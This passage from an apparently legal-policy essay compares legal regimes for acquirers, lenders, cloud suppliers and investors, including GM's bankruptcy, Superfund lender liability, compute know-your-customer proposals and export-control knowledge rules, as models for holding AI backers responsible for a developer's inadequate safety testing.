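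### The General Motors ignition switch

Court orders do not always protect a buyer as fully as they appear to. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009 and sold its main business the next month to a new company backed by the US Treasury. The sale order left many liabilities with the old company, although the new company agreed to cover injuries from accidents after the sale, including accidents in older cars.

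In 2014 New GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, which turned off the engine and could stop the airbags from working. Owners and accident victims sued. New GM replied that the sale order barred many of their claims.

In *In re Motors Liquidation Co.* (2016), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, refused to enforce the order against people with claims over the ignition switch, because they had not received the notice the Constitution requires before a court takes away their claims. The old company should have written to the owners directly, since it knew or reasonably should have known about the defect and car makers keep owners' addresses for recalls. A newspaper notice might have been enough for people it could not identify.

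The appeals court wasn't persuaded by New GM's argument that the owners would have lost anyway because the government urgently needed the sale to go through. It reasoned that the owners might have negotiated better terms if they had known about the defect in 2009, because everyone else was in a hurry to complete the sale.

The notice required depended on what the *seller* knew or should have known. New GM could lose the order's protection even if its new owners had never heard of the switch. An AI acquirer therefore has a selfish reason to find out what the developer knows about injuries and to make sure the developer tells the people affected.

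The Second Circuit also held that the order did not cover claims based only on New GM's own conduct, or claims by people who bought used cars after the sale and had no earlier connection with the old company. On that reasoning, an order in the Character.AI case could not protect the buyer from claims by people who first used the app after the sale.

The ruling did not make New GM liable for the old company's mistakes. Plaintiffs who got past the sale order still had to prove their claims, including any claim that New GM was the old company's legal successor. The ruling also does not bind the Delaware court handling the Character.AI sale, because that court is in a different federal circuit.

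Still, a family that never received direct notice would have a good argument that the order does not bar its lawsuit. Character Technologies had already settled lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so it could hardly claim not to know that its chatbot might have hurt other users. It could also presumably contact account holders more cheaply than General Motors could write to car owners. The buyer should not count on the order to stop a lawsuit from a family whose only notice was a blog post.

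### What a buyer must know about the seller's directors

Shareholders sometimes accuse a buyer of helping a company's directors or managers sell it too cheaply. The Delaware Supreme Court recently ruled for the buyer in two such cases. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the court's rulings on directors' duties affect them.

The first case was about Mindbody, which sold software to gyms and spas. Its chief executive had favored one bidder, the private equity firm Vista, and the company's statement to shareholders left out important contacts between them. Vista had agreed in the merger contract to point out omissions like this, but did not. A trial judge held Vista liable for aiding and abetting the failure to disclose. In *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling against the chief executive but reversed the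 one against Vista, because passively going along with an omission was not substantial assistance.

The second case followed TransCanada's 2016 purchase of Columbia Pipeline Group. Two Columbia executives wanted to retire and had been too eager to sell. TransCanada took advantage by lowering its offer late in the negotiations. The trial judge held that TransCanada should have recognized that the executives were breaching their duties, and awarded roughly $400 million.

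In *In re Columbia Pipeline Group, Inc. Merger Litigation* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed this too. A buyer is liable only if it has actual, not just constructive, knowledge that the seller's directors or managers are breaching their duties and that its own conduct is wrongful.

This makes sense for a negotiation. A buyer is supposed to look for a low price, and weak bargaining by the seller's managers may or may not be a breach of duty. If "should have known" were enough, buyers would have to protect the seller's shareholders from those managers. The argument is much weaker for product safety, since a buyer has no comparable interest in a child getting the wrong dose.

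An AI backer could still cite both rulings if an injured user accused it of aiding and abetting. The requirement to prove the second kind of knowledge would help it most, because a backer that honestly thought it was doing nothing wrong would have a better defense under Delaware's test than under California's, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers read it in Musk's case.

*Mindbody* would help a backer that learned of a skipped test and said nothing, but much less if the backer then paid for the launch, because paying is more than passive awareness.

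### Reporting crimes after a purchase

The Justice Department gives acquirers a reason to look for crimes at a company they are buying. Under a policy announced in October 2023, prosecutors normally decline to charge an acquirer that reports crimes it finds there. Whether it finds the crimes before or after the deal, the acquirer has six months from closing to report them and a year from closing to fix the problem. Prosecutors can adjust both deadlines.

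The acquirer must also cooperate with the investigation, compensate victims where appropriate and give up any profits from the crime. The policy does not cover sham deals, crimes the acquirer already had to report, or crimes prosecutors already knew about. If the crime threatens national security or involves ongoing or imminent harm, the acquirer has to report it sooner.

One recorded use of the policy involved White Deer, a private equity firm that bought the chemical company Unicat in 2020. White Deer learned that Unicat had been selling to customers in Iran and other countries under US sanctions, and reported the sales. In June 2025 the department announced that it would not prosecute White Deer. Unicat also avoided prosecution, but had to give up about $3.3 million. White Deer reported the sales soon after discovering them, but this was more than six months after it bought Unicat and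 before the policy existed, so prosecutors seem willing to be flexible about timing.

The policy has limited use for AI safety because few unsafe practices are crimes. It could matter if the medicine start-up had lied to a state health program about its dosing tests. If the tests were merely too short, an acquirer would have no crime to report to prosecutors.

### Reading the files, then taking control

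Suppose the company buying the medicine start-up finds the failed dosing tests during due diligence, before committing to the deal. It can walk away, lower its offer, or hold back part of the price to cover claims from families. It can also refuse to close until the start-up takes the chatbot off sale. Competition law often prevents a buyer from running the target before the deal closes, so this condition may be the buyer's only way to stop the sales.

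Once the deal closes, the acquirer can take the chatbot off sale itself. If it leaves the chatbot running and another child gets an adult dose, the family can sue the acquirer for its own decision to keep selling, without relying on aiding and abetting or successor liability. The due diligence report would be very strong evidence, because it would show that the acquirer had read the results before it took over.

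Ignorance protects an acquirer much less than it protects an investor. After a merger, the toddler's claim comes with the company whether or not the acquirer opened the files. If the acquirer itself sells the chatbot, product liability law may make it liable for later injuries without proof that it knew of the danger.

In the South Bay case, Judge Saris did not count the mild warning that H.I.G. received before buying the company. A report of failed dosing tests would be much more specific, so an acquirer would have little excuse for waiting for a second warning after closing.

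## Polluted land: how an inquiry before purchase became a legal defense

An AI investor that reads a developer's failed tests can be easier to sue than one that never asks for them. American law on polluted land once had a similar flaw, because a buyer that found contamination lost its best defense. Congress fixed this in 2002, so a buyer can now investigate a site, find contamination, buy the site anyway and avoid paying for the cleanup, as long as it takes reasonable care afterwards.

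### Liability without fault

The Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up hazardous waste and recover the cost from four groups: the site's current owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the waste was dumped, those who arranged the disposal, and transporters who chose the site. They are liable even if they were careful, and one of them may have to pay the whole bill.

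A new owner can therefore owe money for waste that someone else dumped decades earlier. Cleanup can cost far more than the clean land would be worth, as the lawyers Leas and Hannaman (2025) explain in *Managing Lender Liability*. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, the economist Bellon (2021) cites an average cost of $30 million per cleanup in 1995.

Congress exempted lenders that held a property only as collateral and did not participate in managing it. But the law did not explain what counted as participating.

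### The cloth printer's bank

Swainsboro Print Works printed cloth in Georgia. From 1976 a finance company, Fleet Factors, advanced it money against its customers' unpaid bills, with the plant and equipment as collateral. Swainsboro went bankrupt and closed in 1981. Fleet hired a liquidator to auction the equipment, then let a salvage firm take what was left in return for leaving the site "broom clean".

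In January 1984, EPA inspectors found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *U.S. v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), the cleanup cost nearly $400,000, and the government sued Fleet to recover the money.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, sent the case to trial. It could have relied only on what Fleet's agents did at the plant, but it announced a much broader test. A lender involved in a company's financial management could be liable if that involvement suggested that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose". The lender could be liable even if it had never made such a decision or known about the waste.

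That goes further than Judge Saris's reasoning in the South Bay case, where H.I.G. had the power to fix the clinics' violations but had also received warnings about them.

After the trial, Judge Bowen (1993), in *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp*, held Fleet liable for how the liquidator and the salvage firm had acted at the site, not for its influence over the printer's finances. Before they arrived, Fleet had paid the remaining workers and approved shipments and prices, but Bowen thought a reasonable lender trying to protect its collateral would probably have done the same. Leas and Hannaman write that Fleet was liable for its "mere capacity" to influence the printer, which describes the appeals court's test better than the final result.

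### Lenders pull back

Lenders reacted to the 1990 ruling long before the trial. They warned that loans to gas stations, plant nurseries and factories would become more expensive or disappear, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Courts* reported. In a 1990 poll cited by Leas and Hannaman, 43% of community banks had stopped lending to some types of high-risk business. In a survey the next year, 62.5% of banks had turned down applicants because of possible environmental liability. Some banks abandoned polluted collateral instead of foreclosing on it.

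The government thought the banks were overreacting. In its *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1990), the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that lenders had offered no evidence of economic harm and were reading the ruling too broadly. It said that the government had rarely sued lenders and that they could still monitor borrowers. The magazine *Multinational Monitor* (1991) saw the banks' campaign for a complete exemption as a cover for deregulation.

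The surveys suggest that many banks changed their lending, but not that the banks were wrong to do so. If a bank refuses a loan to a factory that handles its waste badly, the law may be working as intended. The harm is greater when a bank refuses every factory because it can't tell which ones are careless.

One commentator asked whether a lender was worse off monitoring a borrower's environmental problems or staying uninvolved. A lawyer for an AI investor could ask the same question about safety tests.

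### The 1996 lender rule

In 1992, EPA issued a rule on lenders' liability for polluted land, but a court struck it down two years later because the agency had no authority to issue it. EPA and the Justice Department then promised to follow the rule in their own enforcement, but that promise did not protect lenders from private lawsuits.

Congress settled the matter with the *Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act of 1996*. Under the act, a lender participates in management only if it takes charge of environmental compliance or runs the site much as a manager would. "Merely having the capacity to influence" a site is not enough, and neither is an unused right to control it.

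The act also lists things a lender can do without becoming liable, including:

- making environmental compliance a condition of the loan, and enforcing it
- monitoring and inspecting the site
- requiring the borrower to clean up
- giving financial advice to a borrower in trouble

A lender that forecloses can keep this protection if it tries to sell the property at the earliest reasonable time.

This let lenders ask questions without legal risk, but it also removed much of their financial reason to ask. To test which effect was stronger, Bellon compared factories in the Eleventh Circuit, where lenders had been most exposed, with factories elsewhere, before and after 1996. In theory, the act could have reduced pollution by making loans cheaper and leaving firms more money for pollution control.

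The 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* reports that firms whose lenders faced less risk of liability polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, with only small effects on production and employment. The 2021 draft found no increase in air emissions that Superfund did not cover, which makes a general decline in environmental standards a less likely explanation. The effect was also stronger among firms close to bankruptcy, the firms lenders have most reason to watch.

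This is good evidence that financial backers can make companies safer when their own money is at risk. But the study compares one group of three states with the rest of the country, so some other regional change could have affected the result. It also covers working factories, so we can learn little from it about vacant land that nobody would finance.

### Buying land you know is polluted

The older "innocent landowner" defense protected a buyer that had investigated the land properly and had no reason to know of the contamination, so a buyer whose investigation found contamination could not use the defense. From 1995, EPA offered guidance on agreements in which it promised not to sue a particular buyer, but the buyer had to negotiate the agreement with EPA.

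The 2002 amendments protect what the law calls a bona fide prospective purchaser. This buyer must make "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase, but can still buy the land if it finds contamination. The protection covers contamination that predates the purchase, and the buyer can't be affiliated with whoever is responsible for it.

After the purchase, the buyer must take reasonable steps to stop continuing leaks, prevent new ones and limit people's exposure to the waste. It must also cooperate with official cleanups, respect restrictions on the use of the land and give any notices the law requires. A buyer that finds leaking drums and does nothing about them can lose the defense.

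The main lesson for AI is that finding pollution does not remove the buyer's defense. The defense depends on what the buyer does about the pollution, so the buyer has no legal reason to prefer a consultant who finds nothing.

### The inquiry step by step

EPA issued the detailed standard in *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005). An environmental professional must carry out or supervise the main inquiry. That person needs one of the following:

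- an engineer's or geologist's license and three years of relevant experience
- a government license to carry out these inquiries and three years of experience
- a science or engineering degree and five years of experience
- ten years of experience

The current rules on what the professional and the buyer must check are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries*.

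| Step | What it involves | Time limit before purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | The current owner and main occupants, and past owners, managers or employees where necessary | 180 days |
| Historical records | Sources such as aerial photographs, fire insurance maps and title records, back to the first buildings or use | One year |
| Government records | Spills, permits and storage tanks at the site, and known problems up to a mile away | 180 days |
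| Inspection | A visit to the site, and a look at neighboring land from its edge or a public road | 180 days |
| Cleanup liens | A search for official claims on the property for cleanup costs | 180 days |
| The buyer's own knowledge | Anything it already knows, what is common knowledge locally, and whether the price is suspiciously low | One year |

If the land was abandoned and strangers may have entered it, the professional must also interview neighbors. A seller's refusal to allow a visit does not excuse the buyer from inspecting the site.

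The professional then writes a report on whether there are signs of contamination, identifies any important gaps in the information, and signs a declaration that the work followed the rules. A buyer can reuse someone else's report if the buyer updates it.

Soil and water samples are optional. The basic inquiry, a Phase I assessment, usually costs between the low $2,000s and the low $3,000s, according to *New CDR Data Could Help Banks Better Assess Enviro Risk* (2024), an article from the bankers' association RMA. Further investigation, called Phase II, cost an average of $12,785 in a 2023 survey.

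### The reports nobody read

Superfund liability created a market for land investigations. Environmental consulting grew in the 1990s because lenders wanted to know whether the land they were financing was polluted, and in 1993 the standards body ASTM published a common method for finding out. Both developments came before the newer defense was added in 2002, so they were due mainly to liability and the older defense.

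It is much harder to tell whether the 2002 protection led to more sales or cleanups. Between 2002 and 2009, EPA also awarded 1,354 grants for investigating and planning the cleanup of disused sites, worth $306.8 million. Many states had their own cleanup programs, and insurers were selling pollution coverage. Any of these could have led someone to buy an old factory. Bellon's study doesn't settle the question because it is about lenders.

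There is better evidence that the inquiry could become a formality. The agency's inspector general checked 35 inquiry reports paid for by EPA grants for *EPA Must Implement Controls to Ensure Proper Investigations Are Conducted* (2011). None contained everything the rules required. Nine lacked the responsible professional's signature, and seven did not mention gaps in the information. EPA relied on the professionals to certify their own work, and one manager said that "as a general rule, nobody" at the agency read the reports through.

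Some of these failures were minor. EPA objected that its rule did not require the exact wording the auditors looked for in one section, although the ASTM standard did. The environmental lawyer Larry Schnapf (2011), in *EPA's Inspector General reviews All Appropriate Inquiries reports*, pointed out that the audit could judge only the documentation, not the quality of the investigations. In the same email discussion, Ben Neal (2011) wrote that some consultants cut cost and quality to win business, and that many firms were reluctant to do Phase I work.

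The sample was also small and came from grant recipients, many of whom would never own the land. A private buyer has more reason to want a good report because it may need to rely on the report in court. But that could be years later, and until then a cheap report is hard to tell from a careful one.

The inspector general had also planned to check whether owners kept up their duties after buying, but did not do so. EPA later agreed to a plan to correct the problems with the reports, and the inspector general closed the file that June, according to *Close-out of OIG Report No. 11-P-0107* (2011).

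### What would carry over to AI

The land defense seems to depend on the heavy liability buyers would face without it, a fixed standard for the inquiry, qualified assessors, and duties that continue after the purchase. AI doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

Land buyers and AI backers differ most in their liability. A land buyer spends about $3,000 to avoid a bill that could reach millions, which it would otherwise owe even if it had known nothing about the pollution. An AI investor or cloud supplier that never looked is often not liable anyway, so it has little reason to pay for a defense. An acquirer is much closer to the land buyer, since it may inherit old claims and be strictly liable for what it sells. For other backers, lawmakers would probably have to create a stricter duty first, such as liability for what they should have known, and then offer the inquiry as a defense.

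A fixed standard is easier to write for land than for AI because the hazards of land change slowly. ASTM has updated its method only four times since 1993. Testing the medicine start-up's chatbot for wrong doses does not show whether it encourages delusions, and nobody has a complete list of harms to test for.

But the land standard mostly prescribes steps rather than a result, and it lets assessors report what they could not find out. An AI standard could do the same by requiring the assessor to read the test plans, results and injury complaints, interview the people who ran the tests, including some who have left, and list any missing tests. These steps would have revealed the start-up's four-day schedule, but would be much less likely to reveal a danger that nobody at the start-up had noticed.

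The 180-day time limit would also have to change, because a site rarely changes much in that time, while a developer can replace its model the day after an inspection. An AI report should probably expire when the model changes significantly. It would be difficult to decide which changes are significant, because even a small change to a chatbot's instructions could alter the doses it recommends.

Qualified assessors would be scarce at first. The land rule can require ten years of experience, but nobody has been testing chatbots like today's for that long. A regulator could accept experience in related fields, such as drug safety or computer security. The 2011 audit suggests that the regulator should not rely on the assessor's signature alone. If it read even a random sample of the reports, assessors would have a reason to do the work properly.

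The continuing duties suit a backer that has control. A new landowner can fence off a leaking drum without asking anyone, and an acquirer can take a chatbot off sale. A fund with one board seat can only use the power it has, for example by withholding money until the start-up repeats its dosing tests. The 1996 lender rule is a better model for such a fund than the buyer's defense, because it lets a lender set conditions, inspect and demand repairs without becoming responsible for the whole site. Without similar protection, a fund's lawyers might advise it not to ask for more tests, because asking could look like taking control.

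Timing also limits how far the buyer's defense can apply to AI. The defense covers waste that was there before the purchase, while most AI backers are paying for something the developer is about to do. Even a perfect inquiry shouldn't protect the fund if it reads that the chatbot recommends adult doses for toddlers and pays for the launch anyway, because it then looks less like the buyer of a polluted site than like someone paying for the next load of waste.

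## Cloud suppliers checking the AI developers they serve

A land buyer investigates once, before the purchase, but a cloud supplier serves a developer for months or years and can stop at any time. It could therefore keep checking after an investor's due diligence has gone out of date. However, a supplier sees much less of a developer's work than an environmental consultant sees of a site.

### What the supplier can see

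Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews with cloud suppliers to work out what the suppliers know about a customer's work.

| Information | Does the supplier have it? | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
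| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Usually | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running a finished one |
| Activity inside each machine | Sometimes | A closer estimate of the computing done |
| Code, training data, test results | Normally not | What the model is and how the developer tested it |

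The supplier estimates the computing used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of full speed. Together, the chips do about 7 × 10^23 operations a day and reach 10^26 after about 145 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting.

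The supplier can also guess what the chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Researchers have trained software on this kind of technical data, and it told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But they mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial data center. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

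None of this shows whether the developer tested its model properly. A supplier can't confirm that a customer ran a particular safety test without looking at its code or data, which cloud contracts generally forbid. If a customer's training run stops on Monday and its chips are serving the public by Friday, the supplier could suspect that the testing was short. But the developer may have tested earlier versions during training, or used another company's machines, so the short gap would be a warning sign at most.

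Newer chips could let a developer prove that it ran a specific test, and what the result was, while keeping everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully proven these techniques in commercial use. They also can't show that the developer chose the right test. For example, the medicine start-up could prove that its chatbot had passed a test of politeness rather than safety.

Some suppliers already know far more than this. The FTC staff found partnerships in which the cloud company could learn how the developer tested its models. An ordinary supplier's ignorance therefore comes partly from its contracts, which the two companies could write differently.

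### Know your customer

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for suppliers of computing power.

The duties would begin at a computing threshold, initially set at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the rules would have affected only a handful of models. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

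Most customers this large order their chips in advance, so the supplier could check these customers before they start. For the rest, the supplier would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer with 20,000 chips would trigger them on about day 72 and day 116. If the developer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the supplier would cut off its access.

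A supplier would have to:

- identify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it
- compare their details with government registries
- ask what the computing is for, and watch for use that doesn't fit the answer
- keep records, including of customers it turned away
- report customers that match the government's description of high risk, for example because nobody can tell where their money comes from

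The government could also order a supplier to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. This is a big advantage over export controls on chips, because a country can't take back a chip it has already shipped.

Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers could also check a developer's reports to the government against its actual computing use, or refuse to run a large training job until the developer proves it has the necessary approvals. A supplier can easily cut off a whole account, but without looking at the customer's code or data, it cannot currently stop one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work alone.

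Both papers treat the supplier as a regulator's assistant and don't discuss whether it should pay damages. Their proposals would still affect lawsuits, because the records could help a court decide who was responsible for an accident and could also be used against the supplier. If one of the supplier's employees noted that a customer's computing use didn't match its stated purpose, and a manager approved more chips anyway, a plaintiff would use that note much as the plaintiffs in the Wells Fargo case used the bank's internal report on a fraudster's accounts.

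Banking history suggests that such rules need enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

### The Commerce proposal and SB 1047

The US government started with foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would make American cloud suppliers verify who those customers are. Suppliers would also have to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024).

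The proposal gave no minimum size for such a model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, with the Commerce Secretary setting the technical details later. The identity checks would apply to all foreign customers, including those renting a single server. Critics said this would invade privacy and make American suppliers less competitive without stopping many attacks.

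Steptoe's *Commerce proposes significant new regulations on AI training and IaaS providers* explained that the proposal imposed no duties by itself, because the department still had to consider comments and issue a final rule. The department had not issued one when Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rest on an older order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, so they are more likely to survive.

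California's SB 1047 would have covered American developers too. It would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, ask about its business purpose, and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's models quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53, the AI safety law California passed the next year, puts its main duties on developers and does not include these requirements for cluster operators.

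Neither measure would have told a supplier much about safety testing. Biden's order required developers to report their safety test results to the government, but it did not say how anyone would verify them. Heim and colleagues suggested that suppliers were well suited to help verify them, although they also said that a supplier can't see the tests.

### What export law means by "knowledge"

Export controls already make some suppliers responsible for what their customers do with computing power, and they define knowledge more broadly than the aiding-and-abetting rules in Florida and California do. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company counts as knowing something if it is sure of it or is aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided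 learning more.

The export-law test for knowledge resembles the Supreme Court's test for willful blindness in the deep fryer case, but it is easier to meet because it doesn't require a deliberate act to avoid the truth. Awareness of a high probability that something is true is enough, so a manager who is nearly certain of the truth about a customer but never gets around to asking has knowledge. The test doesn't cover a manager who never noticed anything suspicious, even if a more careful person would have.

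The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) applied this definition to AI training. The bureau issued it while dropping Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world. The guidance is mainly about companies that send advanced chips to foreign data centers, but it also covers any American company or person who provides support or services knowing that they may help train a model for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The provider may need a license if it knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

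The supplier therefore has to know who the model is for and how they will use it. The use is much harder to find out. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* interprets the guidance as treating the user's identity as a red flag that requires further investigation. A company that ignored this red flag could face enforcement.

The guidance lists 11 new red flags, including these:

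- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US restrictions began.
- The delivery address is a home, but the order is too big for personal use.
- The customer refuses to say where its parent company is based.
- The data center can't confirm that it has enough power and cooling to run the chips.
- A cloud company buying the chips can't confirm that its own users are not based in China.

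The bureau advises sellers to get a signed statement of who will use the chips and why, and written confirmation from the data center that it can run them. It also recommends visiting the data center or sending an independent auditor. A customer's refusal to sign may be a red flag. A seller "may not self-blind" to avoid needing a license.

Publishing the list probably matters as much as the definition. Once the government has told an industry that a certain answer is suspicious, a supplier that gets that answer can hardly claim it saw nothing wrong. In *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*, Hughes Hubbard & Reed expects the bureau to use the guidance in future cases that rely on awareness of a high probability.

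Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that the bureau can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for supporting this kind of training, even if the company did not know enough to violate the rules. Being listed restricts what the company can buy from American suppliers.

A safety regulator could copy this approach. Its red flags might include a developer that will not say who tested its model, or one that moves its launch a month earlier without changing its test plan. The export list works because many of its red flags rely on facts that are easy to check, such as an address or a date of incorporation. Suppliers would need more judgment to recognize signs of poor testing, and most have little experience with them.

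### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show what a supplier can learn without opening a customer's files. In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry did on other companies' clouds.

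On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, as part of mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this use. Nine days after the report, the company announced a new review led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

In September Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never looked at the ministry's content. It found evidence supporting parts of the report, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of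 our customer privacy commitments".

That explanation is only partly satisfying. Microsoft could not listen to the recordings without breaking its promises to the customer, but the evidence it acted on came from its own records, and some of those records probably existed during the first review. The reviewers seem to have learned where to look from the newspaper report. But a supplier cannot tell from a large storage bill what a customer is storing, and a military has many lawful reasons to store data.

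In a lawsuit over services Microsoft provided before the August 6 report, a plaintiff might have to argue that Microsoft should have worked out what the unit was doing. If Microsoft had kept providing the same services after its reviewers confirmed parts of the story, the plaintiff would have had much better evidence of actual knowledge. Companies that supply AI developers could be in the same position if a journalist or former employee reveals that a developer skipped its tests.

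Ending the IDF unit's access to Microsoft's technology may not have achieved much. Within days of the report, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment.

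Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and announced tighter controls on its work with national security agencies, according to Davies and Abraham's (2026) *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) says these include stronger reviews before it signs such contracts. Microsoft will also periodically check whether customers follow its rules, especially in conflict zones, and let employees raise concerns anonymously, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review*. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the inquiry never examined the data itself.

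Microsoft could act without a new law because its contract already prohibited mass surveillance. A cloud supplier could add a clause requiring developers to finish their safety tests before releasing a model. The supplier would still need a way to find out that a developer had broken it, and Microsoft's experience suggests that this information would often come from outside.

### Privacy, evasion and rivalry

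Customers store secrets on rented computers because they trust the supplier not to look. If suppliers had to inspect code and data, developers might move to countries with weaker rules or build their own data centers. The proposals avoid much of this problem by relying on billing records and technical measurements. But foreign customers may not trust even those limits, because a government that can demand a supplier's records for safety reasons might also want them for spying.

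A developer could also split its work among several suppliers and stay below the threshold with each one. Bank customers split their transactions in a similar way when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard for the largest models. If the threshold is just above the current models and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would need more than ten suppliers with enormous clusters, and few exist. This argument is convincing only while better models need so much more computing. If a developer found a way to train a dangerous model below the threshold, it wouldn't need to split the work.

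Suppliers could compare customer records to catch some developers who split their computing work among several suppliers. But antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance on this.

Suppliers' own interests can also bias their checks. A supplier that owns part of a developer makes money when the developer grows quickly, so it has a reason to ignore warning signs. Google, for example, received its note from Character.AI in connection with a cloud contract. A supplier that sells a competing model may instead be tempted to call a rival's testing inadequate and delay the rival's chips, or to use what it learns from the checks to plan its own products. Some developers run their own data centers, so they have no outside supplier to check them. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs and direct government inspections for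 these cases.

### A well-identified customer with an untested model

Even if suppliers solved all these problems, the checks would mostly show who a developer is. That helps keep chips away from a hostile military, but it does little to detect carelessness, because a registered American company with respectable owners can still skip safety tests.

The medicine start-up would probably never face an identity check, because a small company can build its chatbot on someone else's model and use a tiny fraction of the computing that triggers the rules. If it did face a check, it would pass. The supplier might check the company that trained the underlying model, but that company may know nothing about the start-up's dosing tests.

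Suppliers could ask large developers for signed statements like those in the export guidance. Before providing the chips, a supplier would ask which tests the developer planned to run before release and who would run them. Before the launch, it would ask for written confirmation that the tests were finished. The supplier would not have to read any code. But like OpenAI's assurances to Microsoft, the statements would not protect a supplier that had reason to doubt them.

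However, if suppliers were responsible only for what they actually knew, they would have the same reason as investors not to ask whether a developer's work is unsafe. A safety rule would therefore need something like the ban in export rules on "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information.

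## Investors checking safety before they fund

Under UN standards from 2011, an investor should look for harm that its money might help cause. The standards are not law, so the toddler's family could not sue the fund that invested in the medicine start-up for ignoring them. They are still useful to compare with the court rulings, because under them an investor's responsibility depends partly on what it should have known.

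### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The standards are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. *How banks contribute to human rights abuses*, by BankTrack, a group that campaigns on bank lending, explains that a company has greater responsibilities if it causes or contributes to a harm than if it is only linked to it through a business partner.

| Relationship | Example | What the company should do |
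| --- | --- | --- |
| Causing | The start-up sells a chatbot that recommends adult doses for toddlers | Stop, and compensate the victims |
| Contributing | The fund sets a launch date that leaves no time for dosing tests | Stop contributing, press the start-up to fix the chatbot, and share in compensating the victims |
| Directly linked | The fund owns shares, checked the start-up carefully and did nothing to encourage the short testing | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

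An investor that is only linked to a harm does not have to help pay for it, so financial firms have good reason to prefer that label. In January 2017 a group of banks called the Thun Group wrote that a bank would "generally not be considered to be causing or contributing" to harm by its clients. BankTrack's *“Contribution” and “Direct Linkage” to Human Rights Impacts Through Bank Finance* disputed this, as did John Ruggie, who wrote the principles and said he was "deeply troubled" by the banks' paper. According to BankTrack, the UN human rights office then advised that a bank can contribute to harm if its decisions influence a client in a way that makes harm more likely.

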